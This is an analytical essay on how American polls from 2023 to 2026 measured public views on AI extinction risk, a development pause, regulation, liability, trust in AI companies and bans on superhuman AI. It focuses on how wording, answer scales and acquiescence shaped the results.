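Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, a habit called acquiescence. They may want to be polite, or agreeing may take less effort than thinking of an objection. This could inflate support for the extinction statement, which pollsters usually presented as a single sentence to agree or disagree with.

A pollster can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, by showing half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *t* of the rest hold the view in question. Leaving aside people with no opinion, agreement with the original statement is *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*, and agreement with its opposite is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*). These add up to 1 + *a*, so *a* is the amount by which the total exceeds 100%. If 59% agreed with a statement and 56% with its opposite,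 *a* would be 15%, and only about 52% of the rest would hold the view.

Rethink Priorities ran a less demanding test on 2–3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. It asked 2,407 people how far they agreed with the statement and how far they supported it. It varied the order of the two questions, and also the order of the answers so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't favour either side. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

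The result therefore didn't depend on the word "agree". But someone inclined to say yes could say it to both questions, so the test doesn't measure acquiescence the way a reversed statement would.

Support for the statement looks less secure when disagreement is considered as well as agreement. According to AI Impacts, 18% disagreed in YouGov's June poll and 11% in AIPI's July poll. Rethink Priorities found more agreement than YouGov but also more disagreement. Among people who took a side, 69% agreed in the Rethink Priorities survey, 75% in YouGov's and 86% in AIPI's. All three surveys used the same sentence and found far more agreement than disagreement, but the size of the lead varied a great deal.

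In Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks. Others argued that AI was not yet a threat and that other dangers were more pressing. About 9% thought AI would remain under human control. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that someone could reject the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war and still support particular measures to make AI safer.

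Some evidence suggests that acquiescence is not the main source of support for a slowdown. Public First, Data for Progress and AIPI all asked people to choose between competing statements, so nobody could favour a slowdown just by agreeing. In AIPI's poll, support for caution was higher on the questions that offered a choice (72% and 82%) than on the one that asked for agreement (62%). Acquiescence alone would have produced the opposite pattern, but the agreement question also mentioned stopping AI, which made it harder to accept.

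Careless answers are a separate problem. AI Impacts noted that 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents in three surveys said AI was already smarter than humans, and suggested that surveys on AI might attract unusually many absurd answers. Some of those people may have meant it, since a chatbot can recite more facts than any person. But when Public First asked people who had put the risk of extinction below 1 in 100 to explain why, 4% said they had chosen that answer by mistake.

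Random mistakes can't easily create a large majority, because they fall on both sides. Suppose 10% of the respondents to YouGov's balanced version had chosen between supporting and opposing a pause by tossing a coin. Removing them would reduce support from 60% to 55% of the original sample and opposition from 20% to 15%. Among the remaining respondents, support would lead by about 44 points, up from 40.

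### Where the question did change the answer

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity depended heavily on how pollsters asked. The median was 1% in Public First's March survey, which asked about the next hundred years, and 15% in Rethink Priorities' June survey, which asked about the shorter period up to 2100.

The most likely explanation is the answer scale. Public First offered six choices:

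| Risk of extinction from AI in the next hundred years | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Don't know | 28% |

Half of the choices were 1 in 100 or lower. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely could pick an answer near the middle of the list, such as 1% or 10%. Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage instead. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 or 10 looks small, and few people would think to write 0.01. The scale may not explain the whole difference, because the two surveys also used different panels, and one took place before the extinction statement and the other after it.

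The medians make the disagreement look larger than it is. In Public First's survey, 26% of all respondents chose 1 in 10 or more, which is about 36% of those who gave an estimate. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the corresponding share was more than half, because the median was 15%. That is a substantial difference, but much less dramatic than a fifteenfold one. (Public First's own report puts the share who saw a risk of at least 10% at 19% in one place and 26% in another, and it describes the 26% as a share of people with an opinion. The table shows that it is a share of everyone.)

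A single average also does not show how the answers were distributed. In Rethink Priorities' June survey the mean estimate was 26%, well above the median, because some people gave very high numbers. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero. The same organisation's April survey had asked about a shorter period and offered words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction "not at all likely". Evidently many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would not choose zero if they had to give a number.

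Some respondents might also have hidden their fears to avoid sounding unhinged. Elsey and Moss checked for this by asking people what share of the public they thought saw extinction within ten years as at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they saw it that way themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid their fears, but respondents may also have overestimated how worried others were.

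YouGov found that naming a cause could raise concern about human extinction. Early in its second April poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it, although the general question already covered both. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than the broader event that includes it. But the 46% for AI matched the figure from 3 April, even though YouGov had changed the order of the questions, added eight other possible causes and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible.

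Poll results varied even more on whether AI will do more good or harm. The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) found in January that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance.

Rethink Priorities noted that the Monmouth question described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile robots to mind. Monmouth also offered fewer answer choices, so someone who expected slightly more good than harm had to choose between "more good" and "equal". Rethink Priorities let people say how large the difference was.

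The extra answers could explain why the middle group shrank from 46% to 19%, but they can't explain the whole change. They should also have drawn some people from the middle to the group expecting more harm, yet that group shrank by 10 points. The description of AI, the online sample or a real shift in opinion must account for the rest. A real shift would have had to be sudden, because the Monmouth University Polling Institute reported that its January results had hardly changed since 2015. It also reported that even in 1987 only 20% of Americans expected more good than harm, while 39% expected more harm.

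Dropping the middle answers brought the slowdown polls closer together, but it does not reconcile the polls on AI's overall effects. Among those who took a side, a majority of 82% expected more harm in the Monmouth poll, but only a minority of 39% did in the Rethink Priorities survey. Answers to other questions about AI's overall effects also varied between polls. In May, Quinnipiac found that 54% thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% thought it would benefit humanity. In March, 32% of Public First's respondents thought advanced AI would make society safer and 23% thought it would make society less safe.

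The Rethink Priorities respondents took the more favourable view of AI but still supported a pause by two to one. A poll about whether people like AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they want restraint, and vice versa.

### Asking voters after a debate

The experiments above gave the opposing case a sentence at most. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented it at much greater length in its February 2024 *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, which took 3,610 registered voters through an online policymaking simulation. Respondents first read about AI's benefits and the concerns people had raised. For most of the proposals, they next read arguments for and against and rated how convincing each was. They then rated the proposal itself from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

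The researchers based the arguments against regulation on published material from critics such as the Center for Data Innovation, the Federalist Society and the Cato Institute. Each figure in the ranges below is the share of voters who found a particular argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs that make important decisions about people before release | 81–87% | 49–66% | 80.5% | 19.3% |
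| Make companies tell the government, on request, how they trained their AI | 79–83% | 60–68% | 72.2% | 27.3% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | 80–85% | 51–61% | 73.8% | 25.7% |
| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 77–89% | 54–60% | 80.9% | 18.5% |
| Seek a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 85% | 58% | 76.6% | 22.9% |

Most of the opposing arguments convinced more than half of the voters, yet every proposal won by a wide margin. On the treaty for large-scale AI, 58% were convinced by the argument that an international inspectorate would violate national sovereignty and abuse its power, but only 23% opposed the treaty. At least a third of voters must therefore have found this argument convincing and still favoured the treaty. Some of the high ratings may reflect acquiescence, since at least 43% found the arguments on both sides convincing, but when asked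 about the treaty itself, people could not both favour and oppose it.

The strongest argument against testing before release, which 66% found convincing, was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. The weakest, at 49%, was that the market would solve the problem. Among the arguments for testing, 84% found it convincing that caution was better than a huge mess later, even if some innovation was lost, which is close to the case for a slowdown.

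Majorities of both parties favoured all five proposals, although support was higher among Democrats. For example, 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans supported the treaty for large-scale AI. In YouGov's June poll, by contrast, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support a pause. Republicans may be more willing to slow AI than to give new powers to a federal or international agency.

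The Program for Public Consultation did not ask respondents for their view before presenting the arguments, so its results can't show whether the arguments raised or lowered support. Ordinary polls offer only a rough comparison. AI Impacts lists several from 2023 that asked about a federal agency for AI. Among people who took a side, support ranged from 57% in Monmouth's poll to 80% in AIPI's. The 74% support in the Program's simulation falls within that range, so there is no sign that support drops sharply once voters hear the opposing case.

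The simulation had limits as a debate. Arguments in favour came first for every proposal. The section on large-scale AI also included a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including extinction, along with the view of some experts that such fears were unrealistic. The researchers did not ask about a slowdown or a pause. Their results show that support for several kinds of accountability can withstand detailed objections, but showing the same for a pause would take a similar exercise.

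Outside surveys, people seldom hear comparable arguments for and against a policy side by side. Campaigners must choose which warnings to give, and people may believe a warning without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from November 2025, argues that talking to people directly about the most severe risks of AI will not build the civil-society movement that its authors want.

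## Polls on trusting, regulating and suing AI companies

Most Americans in 2023 did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Majorities supported licences, audits, disclosure and legal liability, often by wider margins than they supported a pause. But most people did not trust the government to regulate AI either, and on some questions they preferred to leave regulation to the companies.

### Trust in companies and in government

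The most widely quoted figure comes from AIPI's July poll, in which 82% agreed that "tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" and 13% disagreed. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported it first. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated the figure. When the same voters read brief arguments and chose between government regulation and industry self-regulation, 57% chose the government and 18% the industry, according to AI Impacts. At least a quarter of the sample therefore distrusted the executives but did not choose government regulation.

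Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) found just as much distrust with a positively worded question. Ipsos surveyed 1,023 adults from a probability sample on 16–18 June, so this result doesn't depend on an advocacy group's wording or an opt-in panel. Only 15% trusted the companies and groups developing AI to do so responsibly, while 83% did not. Slightly more people, 27%, trusted the federal government to regulate AI, while 72% did not. Distrust of the companies was similar in both parties (86% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats), but 88% of Republicans distrusted the government on AI, compared with 53% of Democrats.

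Many voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI but doubted that it could do so properly. In a telephone poll of 1,004 registered voters in April, Fox News (2023) found that 76% thought federal regulation of AI was very or somewhat important. Only 39% had a great deal of or some confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 59% had little or none. At least 35% must therefore have thought regulation important but had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do it. These views are compatible, since someone can want food inspections and think the inspectors are incompetent. But people who support regulation in general may still object to a particular regulator.

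An April survey, Morning Consult's *Americans Don't Know What to Think of AI Companies* (2023), found much less distrust of the companies. Nearly equal shares trusted and distrusted them to do the right thing, and about a quarter had no opinion. In the same week, 75% told Ipsos they had little or no trust in companies to develop AI with the public's well-being in mind. The answer scale accounts for part of the difference, because Ipsos's 75% includes the 36% who trusted the companies "a little" as well as the 39% who said "not at all". In May, 70% of Americans who had heard of AI told the Pew Research Center they had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly, as TechNewsLit (2023) reported.

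Polls that asked people to choose between the government and the companies got contradictory answers. In April, Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) asked who was responsible for limiting the risks of AI. In June, Ipsos' *What the Future* (2023) asked what kind of future people most wanted. Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023), commissioned by a campaign group critical of large technology companies, asked who should drive AI policy.

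| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Choice | Government | Companies | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 20–24 April | Who is responsible for limiting the risks of AI? | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| Tech Oversight Project | 28 April–2 May | Who should be the driving force behind AI policy? (Congress or technology companies) | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| Ipsos | 23–26 June | A world where government monitors AI, or one where the companies building it do | 43% | 57% | not offered |
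| AIPI | 18–21 July | Government regulation or industry self-regulation, after brief arguments | 57% | 18% | 25% |

Campaigning organisations commissioned both polls in which more respondents chose the government than the companies, and both polls gave respondents arguments. Tech Oversight Project warned about the "profit motives of technology companies" in the answer favouring Congress, although it credited the companies with deep expertise in the other answer. The two Ipsos questions were worded more plainly, and more respondents chose the companies in both.

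The April result is compatible with wanting strict rules. Someone who thinks a factory is responsible for keeping its waste out of the river may still want an inspector. The June result is harder to explain this way, because respondents chose between monitoring by companies and monitoring by government. Some may have thought that only the companies building AI understood it well enough to monitor it. Distrust of AI companies didn't always lead to a preference for government control.

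In a Northeastern University poll of 1,000 adults in August, reported in AI Literacy Lab's *How Americans see AI* (2023), only 36% wanted government agencies to have a major role in setting ethical standards for AI, and 34% wanted the companies to have one. Respondents could give a role to several groups, and no other group had more support. Yet 64% favoured government regulation, and 56% thought private companies should not be left to set the standards themselves.

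### A federal agency

Pollsters asked about a federal agency to regulate AI more often than about any other way of holding AI companies to account. Monmouth University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023) compared the agency to the FDA, and Rethink Priorities (2023) asked almost the same question in April. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university group that works on regulation and the economy, asked about an agency without the comparison in *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023).

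| Poll | Date in 2023 | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | January | Federal agency similar to the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Data for Progress | March | Dedicated federal agency, after a neutral description | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Rethink Priorities | April | Federal agency similar to the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Ipsos | late April | Oversight body dedicated to AI | 69% | 18% | 13% |
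| AIPI | July | Federal agency | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | September | Federal agency | 62% | 38% | not offered |
| Data for Progress | September | Same as in March | 62% | 27% | 11% |

AIPI and Monmouth found almost the same support for the agency, but opposition was 14% in AIPI's poll and 41% in Monmouth's. AIPI recorded 30% as unsure, while Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it. Many people without a firm view may choose "oppose" when an interviewer offers only "favor" and "oppose". If so, many of AIPI's undecided voters might have opposed the agency if pressed, and its four-to-one margin overstates the consensus.

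The 15-point gap in support between Monmouth and Rethink Priorities is too large to be due to chance. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, and adding Rethink Priorities' sampling error raises the margin for the gap to only about 6. Monmouth polled by telephone before GPT-4 and the pause letter, while Rethink Priorities polled online after both. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap reflects a change in opinion. Data for Progress asked the same question in March and September and got identical results.

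Democrats and younger adults supported the agency more than Republicans and older adults, the groups that had been keenest on a pause. In Monmouth's poll, 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans supported it, as did 76% of adults under 35 and just under half of older adults. Republican support for an agency was higher in Vanderbilt's September survey, at 54%, but still well below the 76% among Democrats.

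### Licences, testing, disclosure and audits

Most other proposals would place a specific duty on the companies. Some polls introduced these proposals with a description or an argument, which the third column shows.

| Proposal | Poll in 2023 | Introduction | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences or certificates for AI developers | Ipsos, late April | none recorded | 74% | 12% |
| Licences, safety evaluations and independent audits together | AIPI, July | brief arguments | 64% | 13% |
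| Proof of safety before the release of advanced models | AIPI, July | brief arguments | 65% | 11% |
| Disclosure of training data | Data for Progress, March | description favouring disclosure | 79% | 11% |
| Disclosure of data sources, training and decision-making methods | Ipsos, late April | none recorded | 77% | 12% |
| Limits on what data AI can train on | Ipsos, late April | none recorded | 66% | 18% |

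AIPI asked about licences, evaluations and audits in a single question, so the results don't show what people thought of licences alone. In September, AIPI asked separately about a government organisation to audit AI, which 64% supported and 14% opposed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*.

Comparing the disclosure questions gives a rough idea of how much a favourable introduction matters. Data for Progress described the case for disclosure first and got 79% support. Ipsos, with no recorded introduction, got 77%. In the University of Maryland's simulated debate, 72% supported a narrower duty of disclosure to the government. Support varied little, but opposition rose from 11–12% in the two ordinary polls to 27% in the simulation. This rise seems to have come from hearing the opposing case or having no easy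 way to stay undecided.

Rules become less popular when people have to choose how strict they should be. Public First asked in March what material AI companies should be allowed to train on. Only 32% said companies should need the creator's explicit permission. Another 19% would let companies use anything unless the creator had opted out, and 21% would let them use anything publicly available. A slim majority thus wanted creators to have some say, but they disagreed about how much.

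### Antitrust and public-utility rules

Some proposals targeted the companies' size. In a March Data for Progress poll, 66% of respondents agreed with a message supporting antitrust action (using competition law against dominant firms), while 23% agreed with the opposing message.

In a September survey of 1,006 adults by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 76% agreed with regulating big technology companies as public utilities, which would have to give small businesses equal access and charge transparent, uniform prices. A smaller majority, 68%, favoured breaking up the big AI companies so that none could control the whole sector.

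Before the utility question, respondents read that three companies had "captured the market" for processing power, but saw no argument for leaving the companies alone. The break-up question included two arguments for breaking up the companies and one sentence giving the companies' argument that they could provide better services if they had more control. Neither question let people say they were unsure.

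These introductions probably raised support. Utility rules had 8 points more support than a break-up, which is a harsher step and came with an opposing argument. But even the break-up was more popular than a federal agency (62%), which the survey introduced with no argument. Someone would have to enforce utility rules, yet at least 14% of respondents, and at least 19% of Republicans, agreed with the rules and opposed a federal agency to regulate AI. Some of these people may have preferred state regulators, which oversee many electricity and water companies. Others probably liked fair prices without thinking about who would check them.

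### Legal liability

Few pollsters in 2023 asked whether AI companies should be legally liable for harm. AI Impacts' summaries of the year's surveys include no such question, and the clearest results come from one sponsor, AIPI. In its September poll of 1,118 voters, 73% said AI companies should be liable for harm from the technology they create, and 11% said they should not.

The result doesn't address the main legal dispute, which is when a company should have to pay. A negligence rule makes a company pay only if it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Supporters of liability could favor either rule, and they could also disagree about whether a company should pay when a customer deliberately misuses its product.

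AIPI's December poll asked whether Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, should be liable when people used its model to make fake pornographic images of real people without their consent. AI Policy Institute's *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reported that 53% thought it should, while 26% thought that only the people who made the images should be responsible. Support was 20 points lower than on the general question, and opposition was more than twice as high.

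In a later AIPI poll, 67% supported holding the company liable if someone used its AI model to help create a virus, and 13% opposed it (AI Policy Institute, *Poll: American Voters Support Liability*). This was also deliberate misuse, so misuse alone doesn't explain the lower figure for Stability AI. People may be more willing to blame a company when the harm could be catastrophic, and they may be more willing to excuse it when one of the answer options blames someone else.

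### The companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online on 24 July and asked about each promise separately. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) gives the main results, and AI Impacts lists both support and opposition for every item.

| Promise | Support | Oppose |
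|---|---|---|
| Internal and external security testing before release | 77% | 14% |
| Systems that show users when AI created something | 76% | 15% |
| Public reports on what AI systems can do and how people should use them | 75% | 15% |
| Cybersecurity to protect model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work | 72% | 16% |
| Research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 70% | 17% |
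| Sharing information with government, academics and other companies | 69% | 20% |
| Letting third parties look for vulnerabilities after release | 66% | 20% |
| Building AI to help address society's biggest challenges | 64% | 23% |

The least popular promise was the only one that called for more AI rather than more care with it. Large majorities still supported all eight, but only 32% of respondents were familiar with the news about the White House, so most were judging the promises from the wording of the questions.

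Forty-eight percent of respondents agreed that they trusted the companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed. But 71% agreed that Congress should turn the promises into law, and 16% disagreed.

Distrust of the companies can't fully explain support for a law, because at least 19% of the sample said they trusted the companies and also wanted the law. Among the roughly 150 people who had used an AI chat or text program in the past month, at least 47% must have said both, since 67% trusted the companies and 80% wanted a law. These respondents might have wanted the law to bind less scrupulous competitors, or they might simply have agreed with several attractive statements in a row.

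The 48% is also very different from the 15% who trusted AI developers in Ipsos' own June poll, five weeks earlier. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The July respondents had just read a list of the companies' promises to act responsibly, and the question was about keeping those promises rather than developing AI responsibly in general. They also had to disagree with a statement to express distrust, and they came from online panels rather than a probability sample. The June figure is the better measure of general trust, while the July figure shows how much a list of promises might improve the companies' image.

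### Why these proposals were more popular than a pause

In AIPI's July poll, 65% of respondents supported proof of safety before release, compared with 49% for a legally enforced pause. Proof of safety also drew less than half as much opposition.

One likely reason is that the popular questions did not mention any drawbacks. A pause means going without something for a time, such as better products or a lead over foreign rivals. Testing and disclosure sound like work for the companies, but such rules could also raise prices, delay useful products or keep small firms out of the market. A requirement to prove safety could hold back a model for much longer than six months if nobody knew how to prove it.

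Support was lower for proposals involving taxes. In Ipsos' late April survey, 74% supported licences, but only 40% supported tax breaks for companies that used AI responsibly, and 41% opposed them. Public First found 33% in favour of a new tax on the use of AI models and 35% against. Respondents therefore did not approve every proposal read to them.

Introductions may also have raised support. AIPI gave brief arguments before asking about licences and proof of safety, while AI Impacts records none before the question about a legal pause. But the two disclosure polls suggest that a favourable introduction added only a few points.

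A halt is more popular when it has a reason or condition attached. In AI Literacy Lab's August poll, 57% thought AI development should stop until there was a global ethical framework, not far below the 64% who favoured government regulation. In December, AI Policy Institute found that 64% supported giving the government an emergency capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research, with 16% opposed. Support for its package of licences, evaluations and audits was about the same, although a shutdown is more drastic. Much of the appeal of regulation may come from the impression that it affects only dangerous AI.

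The same December poll described the European Union's AI Act, a law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, and asked whether the EU should pass it. Forty-eight percent said yes, 13% said no, and 39% had no view. Asked whether the United States needed similar testing requirements for powerful models, "prioritizing safety over speed", 64% said yes. That wording presents a trade-off but makes safety sound much better than speed.

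### How deep the support went

*How do Americans feel about Generative AI?*, by Ipsos' own analyst, described opinion as malleable and most Americans as just tuning in. It also concluded that the public preferred fairly light regulation, which fits one result from the late April survey. Only 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% wanted a minor role and 13% none. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% of the sample supported licences for AI developers but did not want the government to have a major role. Licensing a whole industry is more than a minor role, so many of these people can't have thought through what a licence involves.

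Vanderbilt's survey shows how an opposing argument could reduce support. In the first question, 77% of respondents favoured a team of government experts to help agencies use AI and apply existing laws to it. Respondents then read the objection that government was already too big and should hire private contractors, and the reply that contractors would charge high fees and serve their own interests. Support for in-house experts was then 62%. It dropped from 86% to 82% among Democrats and from 65% to 44% among Republicans. The second question offered a different choice, so the argument may not account for the whole drop. Still, many Republicans who supported the proposal on its own evidently did not prefer it to contractors.

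Few people sided against regulation even when a poll stated the case against it, which is the best evidence that support was not shallow. Tech Oversight Project asked voters to choose between swift action by Congress and a statement that regulation would stifle innovation and put the country at a competitive disadvantage. Swift action won by 54% to 15%, with 31% unsure. In April, Ipsos asked whether unchecked development of AI or government regulation that slowed it down was the bigger risk, and 75% chose unchecked development while 21% chose regulation. The Ipsos question did name a drawback of regulation, and Ipsos put it to a probability sample with no advocacy group involved.

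These results are evidence that the public generally preferred outside rules to none, a preference found in polls by neutral firms as well as by campaigners. They are much weaker evidence of support for any particular rule. Support for new federal bodies was the most likely to weaken, especially among Republicans, who distrusted the government even more than the companies.

### The same questions in 2025 and 2026

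Later poll questions more often mentioned that rules might slow AI down. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That included 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection of polls compiled by a consumer group that favours regulation. In the same survey, 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products.

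The Gallup result is a partial answer to the objection that supporters of regulation ignore its drawbacks. But slower development is a drawback only for people who want AI to advance quickly, and few Americans wanted that in 2023. Gallup did not ask whether people would accept higher prices or fewer jobs in return for safety rules.

Support for requiring approval before release held up in at least one later poll, and the partisan gap disappeared. According to Public Citizen, 73% of respondents to a January 2025 AIPI poll said companies should have to meet security standards and get a government board's approval before deploying advanced models, with equal support from Republicans and Democrats. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% of likely voters wanted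 a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Like the most popular proposals of 2023, an off switch sounds like a precaution with no downside for the public.

Trust in AI companies remained low. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported on a December 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, in which 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Republicans were the more trusting party in this poll, unlike in Ipsos' June 2023 poll, but 74% of them and 81% of Democrats agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

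Americans did not become more confident in the government either. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cited a Fox News poll in which 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This was 4 points more than in April 2023, a difference that could be chance. In May 2026, 77% of voters still told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, while 19% put innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) also reported that 51% said the federal government had a great deal of responsibility for the issue, and 54% said the same of the technology industry.

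## Whether smarter-than-human AI should be built at all

People who ask about a slowdown, a pause or regulation usually assume that companies will keep making AI more capable. In 2023 some critics asked instead what the companies were trying to build and who had agreed to it.

OpenAI's website gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Writers and pollsters in 2023, including Vox, often used the terms interchangeably, although someone could welcome AGI and fear superintelligence.

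### The argument over permission

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox it was strange that people said "we have to be really careful with AGI" when they could have said that nobody needed it. She thought a few companies already held so much power that the public could not collectively decide against AGI. She also argued that wanting to change everything about society is a political aim, which calls for democratic oversight even if the means are technical.

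Some developers had similar doubts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in his newsletter how much permission AI developers need from society before changing it irrevocably. The founders of social networks and ride-hailing companies had expanded with little regard for the societies they were changing. Clark called this "permissionless invention" and asked whether AI developers should do the same.

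Nobody asked the public before introducing the printing press or the telegraph, as Vox pointed out, and consulting millions of people would hardly have been possible then. But neither invention could have wiped out humanity. Governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons only after armies had used them, though in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 they agreed to some limits in advance. None of these treaties is a close precedent for a ban on superintelligence, which would stop people from making something that its developers expect to bring enormous civilian benefits.

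Enthusiasts for AGI hoped it would find cures for diseases, improve clean energy and raise productivity enough to reduce global poverty. These benefits are central to the argument of accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. If these hopes are right, some people would die because of a delay they never agreed to.

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, made a more moderate case in his foreword to a May 2024 report by Public First. He imagined every student with a personal tutor and every patient with instant access to a medical expert. He also argued that voters elect leaders both to represent their wishes and to make informed decisions in their long-term interests. On that view, legislators should consider polls but don't have to follow them.

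The dispute depends heavily on whether a delay would make the technology safer. If superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would result in 10 million deaths that could have been prevented, or 0.125% of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks an extra year of safety work would cut that chance from 5% to 4% should favour waiting, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that waiting would just let less careful developers build it first, should not.

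The argument from consent also raises the question of whose consent counts. In a debate about sending messages to extraterrestrials, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning asked why her opinion should matter more than that of a six-year-old girl in Namibia with exactly as much at stake. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If everyone a technology could kill has a right to be consulted, a poll of American voters leaves out nearly all of them.

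### AIPI's poll of September 2023

YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online for AIPI from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a published margin of error of 3.2 points. According to Vox, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know, so 80% of those who took a side favoured prevention.

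But PC Gamer also quoted the question as asking whether regulation should have "the goal of delaying super intelligence". Delaying superintelligence is different from preventing it, since someone could want it to arrive in thirty years instead of five.

Other AIPI questions suggest that the difference matters. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, reports that 70% supported and 14% opposed "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities". An international treaty to ban any smarter-than-human AI had 49% support and 20% opposition. The word "quickly" leaves room for superhuman AI later, while the treaty would rule it out. As with the legally enforced pause in AIPI's July poll, the strictest proposal had many more supporters than opponents but not a clear majority.

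The September voters also chose caution when AIPI mentioned the benefits they might lose. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 71% thought AI's potential risks were greater than its benefits and that we should err on the side of caution, while 29% thought too much caution would reduce the chance of reaping the benefits. These figures add up to 100%, so they leave out undecided voters. The cautious answer also combined two opinions, so neither answer fitted a voter who expected more benefit than harm but still wanted to be careful.

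Still, 55% of these voters supported a proposal in Congress to expand access to AI education, research and training, while 24% opposed it. They were warier of open-sourcing powerful models, which means publishing them for anyone to run or alter. On that question, 47% were opposed and 23% in favour. Asked which was the higher priority, 65% chose keeping dangerous models from bad actors and 22% chose providing AI's benefits to everyone.

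Support for such systems was limited even before ChatGPT. In GovAI's 2018 survey, according to AI Impacts, 31% supported developing machines that could outdo the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, 27% opposed it, and 42% took neither side. The two polls can't show how far opinion moved in five years, because GovAI described something closer to AGI than to superintelligence and asked about developing it rather than regulating it.

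### Bans in the Sentience Institute's survey

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of respondents supported banning the development of AGI that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Support was higher for global bans on sentience in AI, meaning the capacity to feel (70%), on AI-enhanced humans (71%) and on robot-human hybrids (72%).

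The ban on smarter-than-human AGI was the least popular of the five, and some respondents may simply have agreed to each ban as it came up. Another pair of questions gives a rough idea of how common that was. 71% said they supported regulation to slow AI, but when the institute asked about opposition instead, 37% said they opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, so if everyone had a view, about 8% would have agreed with whichever version they were asked.

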